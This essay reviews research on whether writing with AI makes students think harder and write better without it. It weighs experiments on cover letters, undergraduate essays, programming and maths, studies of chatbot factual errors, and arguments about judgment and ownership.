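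*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI complements the expertise of statisticians, but that the same help may hide errors and gaps from students who aren't ready to notice them. Suppose an AI tool is given data with five measurements from each patient and runs a test that assumes the observations are independent. An experienced statistician would see the mistake at once, but a student would see a finished analysis with a small p-value and wouldn't know to ask about the assumption, however skilled they were at prompting.

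This agrees with Anders and Dux Speltz, who also hold that writing with AI needs human expertise. It helps explain who benefits from their course. The journalism student who taught ChatGPT the rules for a lead could do so because a journalism programme had already taught the student those rules. But it casts doubt on the condition that students be trained in prompting. If subject knowledge matters more than that training, an untrained historian may think harder about an AI draft on the French Revolution than a trained prompter who knows no history. Researchers could test this by having trained and untrained students write with AI both in their own major and outside it. The Iowa course, whose students came from 22 majors, would have been a good place to try.

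Evidence from adults at work suggests the same. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) summarises a controlled writing experiment at a financial technology firm, with participants split into three groups by relevant expertise. AI helped people do unfamiliar tasks faster but didn't eliminate the gap between novices and experts.

The gap in scores between novices and experts nearly disappeared in *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support Non-experts in Learning Analytics*, where Ochoa, Huang and Shao had people with different levels of experience use ChatGPT to describe educational data. This may be because describing data takes less judgment than interpreting it. But similar scores don't necessarily reflect similar thinking. If ChatGPT supplied the knowledge that the novices lacked, they did well because they had less to work out, which wouldn't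 reassure a teacher who wanted them to learn that knowledge themselves.

A student writing with AI needs to know both the subject and how to write about it. A biology major may spot a false statement about enzymes in an AI draft but miss that the paragraph has no point. In a semester, the Iowa course could teach something about writing but not about 22 subjects. Its students had to know their subjects already, and first-year students would have known less.

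### Rules and encouragement from instructors

Teachers can also change how students use AI without teaching them to prompt. In 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,000 US college students and distinguished between executive help, where a student wants a quick solution, and instrumental help, where a student wants to understand something or build a skill. Most students used AI for executive help. Students whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were significantly more likely to use it to learn, according to the university's news story *AI is changing how students learn* (2025).

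The story's summary goes further, saying that most students take shortcuts "unless professors actively guide them". The survey can't establish that, because professors who encourage thoughtful use may also set more interesting assignments, and students who already use AI to learn may be more likely to remember the encouragement. Even if the link is causal, encouragement is much less than a course in prompting. A professor who says "ask it to explain the step you don't follow" makes the purpose of the assignment clear without teaching a prompting technique.

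Students elsewhere seem to have used AI for instrumental help more often. Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes surveyed students at Middlebury College, a highly selective college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. IZA's *AI is changing higher education* (2025) reports that more than 80% used AI for their studies, mainly to improve their understanding rather than to automate coursework. Students at such a college may be unusually motivated or unusually aware of how they ought to answer. But if their answers are roughly true, many students use AI thoughtfully without a course like Iowa's.

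Reyes also ran a randomised experiment, which tested the effect of access to AI, not of a course in using it. Students spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. This looks a lot like the change Anders describes, from producing sentences to the work around them. So at least part of the change may come from the tool itself, or from a task that gives students a reason to read.

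*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) notes that college policies range from outright bans to free use, often without clear evidence that they work. A rule about when students may use AI could affect their thinking more directly than a lesson in prompting does. A librarian writing for the American Historical Association suggests that history students first build the skills of the discipline in class, through exercises such as close reading, and use AI only once they know enough to evaluate its output. A teacher can apply the same idea within one assignment by requiring students to write a paragraph of their own before the first prompt. This rule takes a minute to explain and applies even to students who would rather not think, though they could have AI write that paragraph too.

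Another kind of rule, suggested in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, is that students record which system they used, their prompts, the output, the alternatives they considered and the decisions they made. The Iowa students documented their process in a similar way, but a teacher could require these records in any course, including one with no prompting lessons. A class that kept records but had no prompting lessons would make a good comparison group for the next version of the Iowa State study.

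## Whether students write better afterwards without AI

Teachers care how hard students think mainly because they expect thinking to lead to learning. Both sides of the debate over AI tend to assume that it does. Anders presents the extra thought as good news, while critics of AI assume that students who make less effort will learn less. The obvious test is to see how well students write once the AI is taken away. Anders and Dux Speltz did not do this, and they acknowledge that lasting effects remain untested. Fan and colleagues tested transfer, but with quiz questions rather than a second piece of writing.

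### Practising with an AI editor

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira and colleagues (2025) ran the check on cover letters for job applications. Their main experiment involved 2,238 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age was 36, and about three-quarters had a college degree.

Participants first had two minutes to improve a badly written letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of writing for busy readers: use fewer words, make reading easy, make the text easy to navigate, use enough formatting but no more, and make it easy to respond. The researchers then split them at random into three groups. One group rewrote a new letter with an AI tool that instantly revised text according to the five principles. They could edit the result, and 95% did. Another group rewrote the letter without the tool, and the last group did no practice.

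Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite another letter without AI, with a bonus for good work. Most came back the next day and did it again. GPT-4o scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each of the five principles, and the researchers averaged the scores.

| | Before the lesson | During practice | Test without AI | Test a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | 3.32 | 6.05 | 5.01 | 5.34 |
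| Practised without AI | 3.32 | 4.58 | 4.53 | 4.79 |
| Did not practise | 3.31 | – | 4.41 | 4.73 |

People who had practised with AI wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone. The gap was 0.38 standard deviations, so someone picked at random from the AI group would outscore someone from the other group about 61% of the time. The AI group's lead was about two-thirds smaller than when they had the tool, which is a good reason not to judge a writer's skill by work done with AI.

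An AI model might favour letters that resemble its own writing, so the researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of letters as if they were hiring. Letters from the AI group had a small but real advantage, winning 54% of their comparisons, against 50% for letters by people who practised alone and 47% for letters by people who didn't practise.

The researchers measured effort by time, keystrokes and the participants' own ratings. All three measures were lower for people who practised with AI, but the paper reports inconsistent figures for time and keystrokes. Participants rated their effort at 5.9 out of 10 with AI and 6.5 without. The main text gives practice times of 3.73 minutes with AI and 4.17 without, but a supplementary table gives 6.62 and 6.76, a difference that could easily be chance. The text also reports that AI users typed roughly a quarter as much, while the table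 gives averages of 383 keystrokes with AI and 431 without.

In a further experiment with 2,003 people, Lira and colleagues replaced the group that skipped practice with one that looked at a letter rewritten by AI but couldn't edit it. This group spent about three minutes less on the task than the people who practised alone, but scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the test and did as well as the people who practised with the AI tool. The result was much the same a day later among the 633 people who returned. AI probably helped mainly by showing people what a good letter looks like.

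The researchers also compared AI with help from 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience and who revised participants' letters and commented on them. On the later test, participants who had used AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those the editors had helped. But the people choosing whom to interview had no preference between the two groups' letters, so the claim that AI taught better than the editors depends on ratings by another AI. Participants who searched Google for examples and tips did worse than both groups.

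### More skill from less effort

These results count against the view that AI harms learning by saving effort, because people who practiced with AI put in less effort but learned no less than people who practiced alone. Most of the 150 people whom Lira and colleagues asked to predict the outcome held this view, and 65% expected practice alone to teach more.

The results are also a problem for Anders and Dux Speltz. If people can improve by looking at a good example for a minute or two, "more thought" is a weak argument for having students write with AI, because the extra thought may not improve their writing. The participants also improved without a course in prompting. Even if everything the Iowa students wrote about planning and evaluating is right, they might have learned more about writing from reading ten good essays.

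People who practised alone, by rewriting for a few minutes, did hardly any better on the test than those who didn't practise, and the small difference could be chance. Practice with AI therefore had to teach only a little to do better, so the comparison doesn't show that effort is unimportant. Such a small gain would be expected if people didn't know what they were doing wrong. Someone who writes long, dense paragraphs and has no example to compare them with will probably write more of them.

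Older research on mathematics fits this explanation. Lira and colleagues cite studies in which worked examples, which show each step of a solution, helped learners more than explanations alone. A beginner who has seen how a problem works can put effort into understanding the method instead of guessing at it. This effort may still be necessary, and the experiment did not remove it. Unlike a student who glances at ChatGPT's essay before submitting it, the participants had just had a lesson on what to look for and knew that they would soon have to write for money without AI.

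Jennifer Meyer, who studies AI feedback at the University of Vienna, takes a similar view. According to The Hechinger Report, Meyer suggests that students ask ChatGPT for a sample essay, study its arguments, structure and vocabulary, and then write a new draft in their own words. Meyer expects this to work only if students put in time and think critically about the sample.

Participants who practised with AI learned more than the others but thought they had learned about the same amount, so self-reports would not have shown the effect here either.

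### From cover letters to college essays

Revising a cover letter is a poor test of how well someone writes a college essay. The participants had seven minutes to make someone else's letter clearer. They had little to plan because they started with an existing letter, and they didn't have to find a thesis or deal with an objection to it. In Flower and Hayes's terms, the test measured reviewing and translating far more than planning.

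In the scores for each principle, formatting accounts for nearly half of the AI group's lead over those who practised alone, and formatting and easy navigation together account for nearly three-quarters. A person can learn both from a single example, by noticing that the good letter has bold type and short sections, but bold type won't improve a history essay much. On the principles of using fewer words and making reading easy, the AI group led by less than 0.3 points out of 10.

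Lira and colleagues acknowledge this limit, pointing out that a finished answer in mathematics or programming doesn't reveal the procedure that produced it. A finished essay probably reveals part of the procedure. A model essay on free buses can show a student how to arrange an argument, but not how its writer discovered that the real problem was the timetable.

A closer match is the randomised experiment at Middlebury College in which students with AI drafted less and read more, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of them could use AI. A week later they all wrote another essay on the same subject, answering a different question without AI, notes or internet.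 They hadn't known there would be a second essay, and almost none had looked anything up in between.

When students later wrote essays without AI, graders gave them an average of about 4.8 out of 10 if they had been allowed AI earlier and 4.5 if they had not. A gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time even if AI made no difference, so the evidence for better essays overall is weak. It is stronger for two of the five qualities that graders scored separately: the use of evidence and examples, and style and clarity. Students who had been allowed AI also did better on a knowledge test straight after the first session, and kept part of that lead a week later.

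The better essays may not show that the students had become better writers. Both essays were on the same subject, so students who had learned more about carbon capture had more to say about it, which would explain their better evidence. Knowing more might even explain their clearer style, since people tend to write more clearly about things they understand. The researchers would have needed to give the students a new subject to find out whether their writing had improved.

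Meyer did this in a study published in 2024, which The Hechinger Report also describes. About 200 German high school students revised an essay in English with AI feedback, and 250 others revised without it. The students with feedback produced stronger revisions, but did no better than the rest when everyone then wrote on a new topic. One round of feedback is very little teaching, and a single round from a teacher might well not have helped on the new topic either. Still, a student can clearly improve an essay with AI without becoming a better writer.

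In the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes also read the students' chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61% had only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9%, or about six people, had only had it do the work for them. Those six or so submitted essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but when they wrote unaided a week later, they had lost the whole advantage. Critics of AI would predict this result, but the group was very small, and its members had chosen to use AI this way. They may have been less interested in the subject from the start.

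Students in both groups worked for about 33 minutes, probably because there was little else to do in the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes warn that many students would normally use AI to finish sooner. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users' losses on exams were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got about the same exam scores as those students.

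### Explaining the work or doing it

The best overview of such research is Stanford University's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), in which Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Of the 868 papers new since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or similar designs, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. The collection consists mainly of preprints and will have missed some journal articles. Although the review is about schools, most of the new studies took place in universities or with other adults.

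Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material, practise or get feedback than when they use it to produce their work. Neither use helps consistently. Several trials of AI tutors and hints found no gain over ordinary materials, and students often enjoyed working with AI without learning more.

The results are mixed, and journalists drew different but fair conclusions from them. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reported for Education Week that some uses of AI were more promising than others but that almost all came with caveats. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, wrote for the education news site Chalkbeat that most AI tools don't help students learn.

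The economist David Deming was more encouraged. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counted 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, 16 mixed or null, and 10 negative. The proportions were almost the same among the 14 studies whose researchers had definitely registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that researchers had simply withheld bad results. But a count gives a small gain on a quiz the same weight as a large loss on an exam. Deming still thinks it is bad to let AI think and write for you, and recommends doing your own thinking first.

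Even the studies that passed the Stanford screening need to be interpreted carefully. Walker and colleagues cite Kosmyna's experiment as evidence that undergraduates did worse without AI after using it, though only its small fourth session could have shown this. They also say the Middlebury experiment found no gain in the overall quality of unaided essays, but the October version of that paper reports the borderline gain. They may have used an earlier version, and a result that changes so easily between versions is a poor basis for policy.

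In one trial in the review, Cao and colleagues had 199 US college students practise with AI feedback. Some got the correct answer and an explanation straight away, while others got encouragement, prompts and hints first. The students who got hints first reported more mental effort but scored lower on the later test. This result seems to contradict the usual assumption among designers of educational chatbots that hints are better because they make students work.

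Experiments in mathematics and programming also suggest that how people use AI matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some Turkish high school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice, gave others one that offered hints but no answers, and left the rest with their textbooks. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Those with the hints solved 127% more and did about as well on the test as students without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz and did not finish significantly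 faster. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, whereas four who had AI write all the code averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking AI to fix or check their code, averaged just 24% despite taking the longest of all the AI users, so spending more time did not guarantee learning. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, jenniferplusplus objects that the programmers without AI also lacked ordinary aids such as code completion, that everyone worked under needless time pressure, and that the quiz came immediately after the task. Poor tools and stress should have lowered the scores of the programmers without AI, yet they did better. However, having to work out every detail may have taught them more than they would learn in a normal job. The objection about the quiz's timing is harder to answer, because there was no later test to show whether the difference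 lasted.

### Weeks and months later

The research on writing has the same gap. Lira and colleagues waited a day before their last test, and Contractor and Reyes waited about a week. *Moving Beyond Review* (2026), a randomised trial of AI support for reflective writing, had a delayed test up to seven days later. Walker and colleagues found no adequate evidence in any subject on whether gains from AI last longer than this.

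Some studies run for months, but they don't test whether students write better afterwards without AI. In a five-month programming course for 770 Taiwanese high school students, everyone had the same AI tutor, and the researchers varied only the order of the exercises. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) followed 283 Estonian undergraduates who got AI feedback on their reflective essays for a semester. The students found the feedback helpful more often than not, but about a tenth of their appraisals were negative, and these grew more common towards the end. Karjus and colleagues conclude that AI feedback is a fast source of advice but won't produce better reflection by itself. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how the students' writing would have developed without the feedback.

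A week is too short to settle the dispute because both sides' claims are about habits. Critics fear that students who delegate their writing to AI for years will miss practice they need. Anders and Dux Speltz hope that students who learn to plan and judge their work with AI will keep doing so. A single session can't produce either result, and a clear gain the next day could fade or reverse with regular use.

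Lira and colleagues mention one hopeful case from outside education. Since AI surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, professionals have made better and more original moves. They had a strong reason to learn from AI because they still had to play their matches without it. Students whose teachers accept AI in every assignment don't have that reason. A lottery for places on the Iowa course could also show whether the course makes students better writers, if those who won places and those who didn't all wrote a supervised essay on a new subject before the course and again a semester after it ended.

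## Whether better AI tools remove the extra work

The Iowa State students learned to write with the AI of 2023 and 2024. The first class mainly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing AI chatbot, along with some image and video tools. AI has improved a great deal since then. Hanna Burr, the graduate student in creative writing, allowed for improvement at the time, telling Iowa State University's news service that AI couldn't replace writers "at least in its current form".

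Some of the extra work in the course came from defects in the tools. Students had to catch invented facts, rework requests that got vague replies and, like the journalism student, teach ChatGPT the rules of a genre. Better tools should reduce this work. Even with perfect tools, someone would still have to decide what a text is for, know what they think about its subject and answer for it when a reader objects. For example, a student who submits a flawless scholarship essay about wanting to be a nurse may still have to explain that choice in an interview.

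Better models can fix only some vague replies. They guess more accurately what a student wants and can prompt the student for details, but they can't find out what the student hasn't yet decided. Older tools gave replies so bland that the student could see a decision was missing. A better model may fill the gap well enough that the student doesn't notice it.

### The errors that remain

CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, reported in August 2026 that AI had become better at basic facts but was nowhere near reliable enough to be a main source. Tests on questions about voting support both claims. In 2024, expert testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of AI models' answers inaccurate. One model's answer was that Californians could vote by text message.

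McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a larger test of seven chatbots. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

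The two tests used different questions and standards, so the fall from a half to a seventh doesn't measure progress. The standard matters a lot. A study reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Voting rules are also hard for chatbots because they differ between states and change between elections. An essay on the French Revolution relies on facts that don't change, and chatbots probably get more of those right.

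Fewer errors don't necessarily mean less work for a careful student. To use invented figures, suppose an AI draft contains 20 factual statements and each takes two minutes to check. If 5% of such statements are wrong, the student finds about one error for every 40 minutes of checking. If only 0.5% are wrong, finding one takes nearly seven hours. Checking a draft takes 40 minutes in both cases, but in the second it will seem pointless to almost everyone. Students may therefore check less as tools improve, long before checking becomes unnecessary.

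Some errors have also become harder to check. The Iowa students learned to watch for invented sources, which a quick search usually exposes. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study from early 2026 in which Google's AI Overviews cited sources that did not support the answer in 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. To catch this kind of error, a student has to read the source.

### Stance and engagement

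Hyland's finding that ChatGPT's essays are fluent but weak in stance and engagement dates from 2026, but the essays are older. The five studies behind this finding use the same 145 essays by ChatGPT and 145 by British students. In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) identify the model as ChatGPT 4.0, or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Some of the students' essays are much older. One student looks forward to the completion of a tunnel to Europe, so must have written the essay before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994.

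Jiang and Hyland counted words and phrases that show a writer's stance, such as "perhaps", "inevitably" and "in my view". Students used 37.55 per 1,000 words and ChatGPT used 12.26. The students referred to themselves 250 times and ChatGPT six times. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024) found a similar gap in engagement features, which include questions to the reader and personal asides. Students used 16.99 of these per 1,000 words and ChatGPT used 5.40.

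Using more stance markers doesn't make an essay better, as Jiang and Hyland acknowledge. The students used more of them than published research articles do, perhaps because they were inexperienced and overdid it. The prompt also matters. The researchers asked ChatGPT for 16 persuasive essays on a topic, and Hyland explains that they did little to refine the prompts because they wanted its default style. Their papers describe the role they assigned it in three different ways: an expert in academic writing, someone competent in academic writing and a competent university student. If they did ask for an expert, they should have expected fewer personal remarks.

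Hyland accepts that newer models may give different results. A student could probably have closed much of the gap Jiang and Hyland measured even with GPT-4, by asking it to write in the first person and put a few questions to the reader. But a student who submits an essay that says "I firmly believe" still has to work out whether they believe the claim, even if software wrote it.

### What counts as surface-level

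Anders's statement that AI handles only "surface-level writing" no longer describes what AI can do. By late 2026, AI models were producing original mathematical proofs and carrying out long tasks unaided. Finding a proof means choosing an approach, seeing that it fails and trying another, which takes demanding planning and reviewing. However, a proof has a fixed goal and a computer can check it, so success in mathematics doesn't guarantee good judgment about an essay.

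The description was doubtful even in 2023, because at least one student was already using ChatGPT for ideas. According to Iowa State University, the student used it early in the first semester to help develop characters and plot points for a piece of fiction.

Anders's statement makes more sense as a claim about what students should keep doing themselves. Read that way, it doesn't depend on how good AI is. Translation software has been good for years, and French teachers still assign translations because they want their students' French to improve.

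Owning a text is slightly different from learning by writing it. A politician can own a speech that someone else wrote by understanding it, agreeing with it and defending it the next day, but this doesn't teach the politician to write speeches. A student could likewise meet the demand of ownership by studying an AI draft closely, changing what they disagree with and being ready to explain the rest, and still miss the practice that the assignment was meant to provide.

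Writers may also feel less ownership of their work as AI tools improve, because better tools offer longer generated text and more ready-made ideas. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, a paper on the design of AI writing support, summarises research in which these features often reduced writers' sense of control and ownership. The paper also mentions evidence that design can help, for example by tracking which parts of a text came from the AI.

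### A better text and a weaker judge

Anders puts the boundary between sentences and ideas. In *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026), Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, puts it between the first attempt to say what the problem is and the later work on the language. Fourie argues that delegating that first attempt can leave "a better text and a weaker judge".

Fourie gives the example of a historian with a document that the standard explanation of events can't account for. If the historian asks AI for a draft before writing anything, it will usually return a clear version of the standard explanation. The historian can edit this draft, but is then comparing revisions of a finished text instead of building an account from the archive, and may never give the document the attention it deserves.

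Suppose a writer has 40 hours, and each version of an argument takes seven hours to draft and one to check. The writer can try five versions. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, the writer can try 20, and total checking time rises from five hours to 20. On these figures AI does lead to more judging, as Anders would expect, but only if the writer still spends 40 hours. A student who is content with five versions can finish in ten hours, with no more checking than before.

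Even if drafting took no time, only 40 versions would be possible, because each still takes an hour to check. Fourie assumes that AI greatly reduces the effort of producing text but only slightly reduces the effort of judging it. That assumption is less safe than it was, since AI can check some work too. Fourie had AI models audit the article's mathematics before verifying it personally. The assumption is safer for the historian, who has to compare the draft with what is in the archive.

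The second half of the argument is about the writer. Fourie treats judgment as a skill that fades without use:

judgment next year = (1 − δ) × judgment now + L(g, r, v, f)

Here δ is the share that fades, and L is what the writer gains from putting a problem into words (g), revising (r), verifying (v) and getting feedback (f). Delegating the first wording to AI reduces g, but delegating the language afterwards need not, because the writer has already put the problem into words. AI can also increase the other three, for example by criticising a student's draft, so Fourie's model doesn't imply that using AI is always harmful. It does imply that the right amount of delegation depends on how much one values the writer's future judgment, which an editor can ignore when assessing a single article but a university has to consider when teaching first-year students.

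The distinction is useful for people writing in a second language. In another of Fourie's examples, one such researcher takes three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one. Help with that page removes extra work that has nothing to do with the quality of the research. Most of the Swedish doctoral students used ChatGPT in roughly this way, on text they had already written.

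Fourie also suggests two reasons why a writer who starts from an AI draft may not get far from it. The draft becomes the standard for judging alternatives, so those that resemble it seem better than they are. The writer can also do nothing and still have a plausible essay instead of a blank page. Both problems could get worse as AI improves, because a good draft gives the writer less reason to start again. Fourie accepts that stopping early is sometimes sensible, but a student who does so still misses the practice.

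### How strong Fourie's evidence is

The closest experiment Fourie cites is by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who gave 2,582 people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a public question. Those who saw the suggestions ended up about 0.4 points closer to that side on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Most thought the suggestions were balanced, and warning them made no measurable difference. Reading the same arguments as ordinary text moved people less. So AI can influence writers' opinions as they write, but the experiment didn't test whether people judge later drafts by the first one.

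Fourie cites an analysis of 86 studies as evidence that people benefit from producing something themselves. In those studies, people who generated material did about 0.4 standard deviations better than people who read it. Most of the studies tested memory for simple words and phrases, which is very different from judging an argument, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex.

Fourie acknowledges these gaps and describes writing first as a practice to test. Nobody has tested the two predictions about first drafts on scholars. The advice may also suit beginners less well, because the cover-letter experiments suggest that they may need to see a good example first. A first-year student who has never seen a good argument may have little to put in a first account.

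Warner's objection that writing is thinking also applies to Fourie's advice, and the economist Deirdre McCloskey made a similar objection in 1985. Fourie accepts that writing forms ideas, and that separating ideas from their wording works worst for original arguments based on unsettled evidence. Many of the best university essays make such arguments.

### Directing AI as the skill to teach

Others would reply that students should practise the work they will do after they graduate. If AI writes most first drafts in a student's future job, the scarce skill will be telling it what to produce and deciding whether the result is good enough. Anders, whose emphasis on having a clear intention is close to this view, told Budlong that there would be AI courses "in nearly every discipline". Dux Speltz had noticed that employers advertising for English professors were asking for an interest in generative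 AI.

Students can also feel that directing AI improves their writing. One student in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), a study of a course that combined feedback from AI and classmates, went from seeing revision as editing to seeing it as "critical reconstruction". This is again self-report, but the course did involve revision and feedback, two of the things Fourie says build judgment.

Some skills for directing AI go out of date. The first class practised chain-of-thought prompting and learned a separate technique for each tool, but many current models work through a problem in steps without being prompted to. Stating a purpose and judging a result are still useful skills, but writing teachers have always taught them.

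Dux Speltz defended new tools with the example of word processors, which removed the need for typists, though women who had done that work moved into new and often higher positions. The example is encouraging about jobs but less helpful about learning, because typing someone else's letter was never the main way to learn what it should say. Writing an essay may be one of the main ways to learn what makes an argument good, which someone directing AI needs to know.

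The syllabus for Writing Commons' *Writing with AI*, a University of South Florida course, says that students will reach a position "that is genuinely yours" and that no AI can do this for them. That will remain true however much the software improves. But the course can achieve this only by making students weigh the evidence themselves, because a student with a late-2026 model could submit a well-argued position on almost anything without having formed one of their own.
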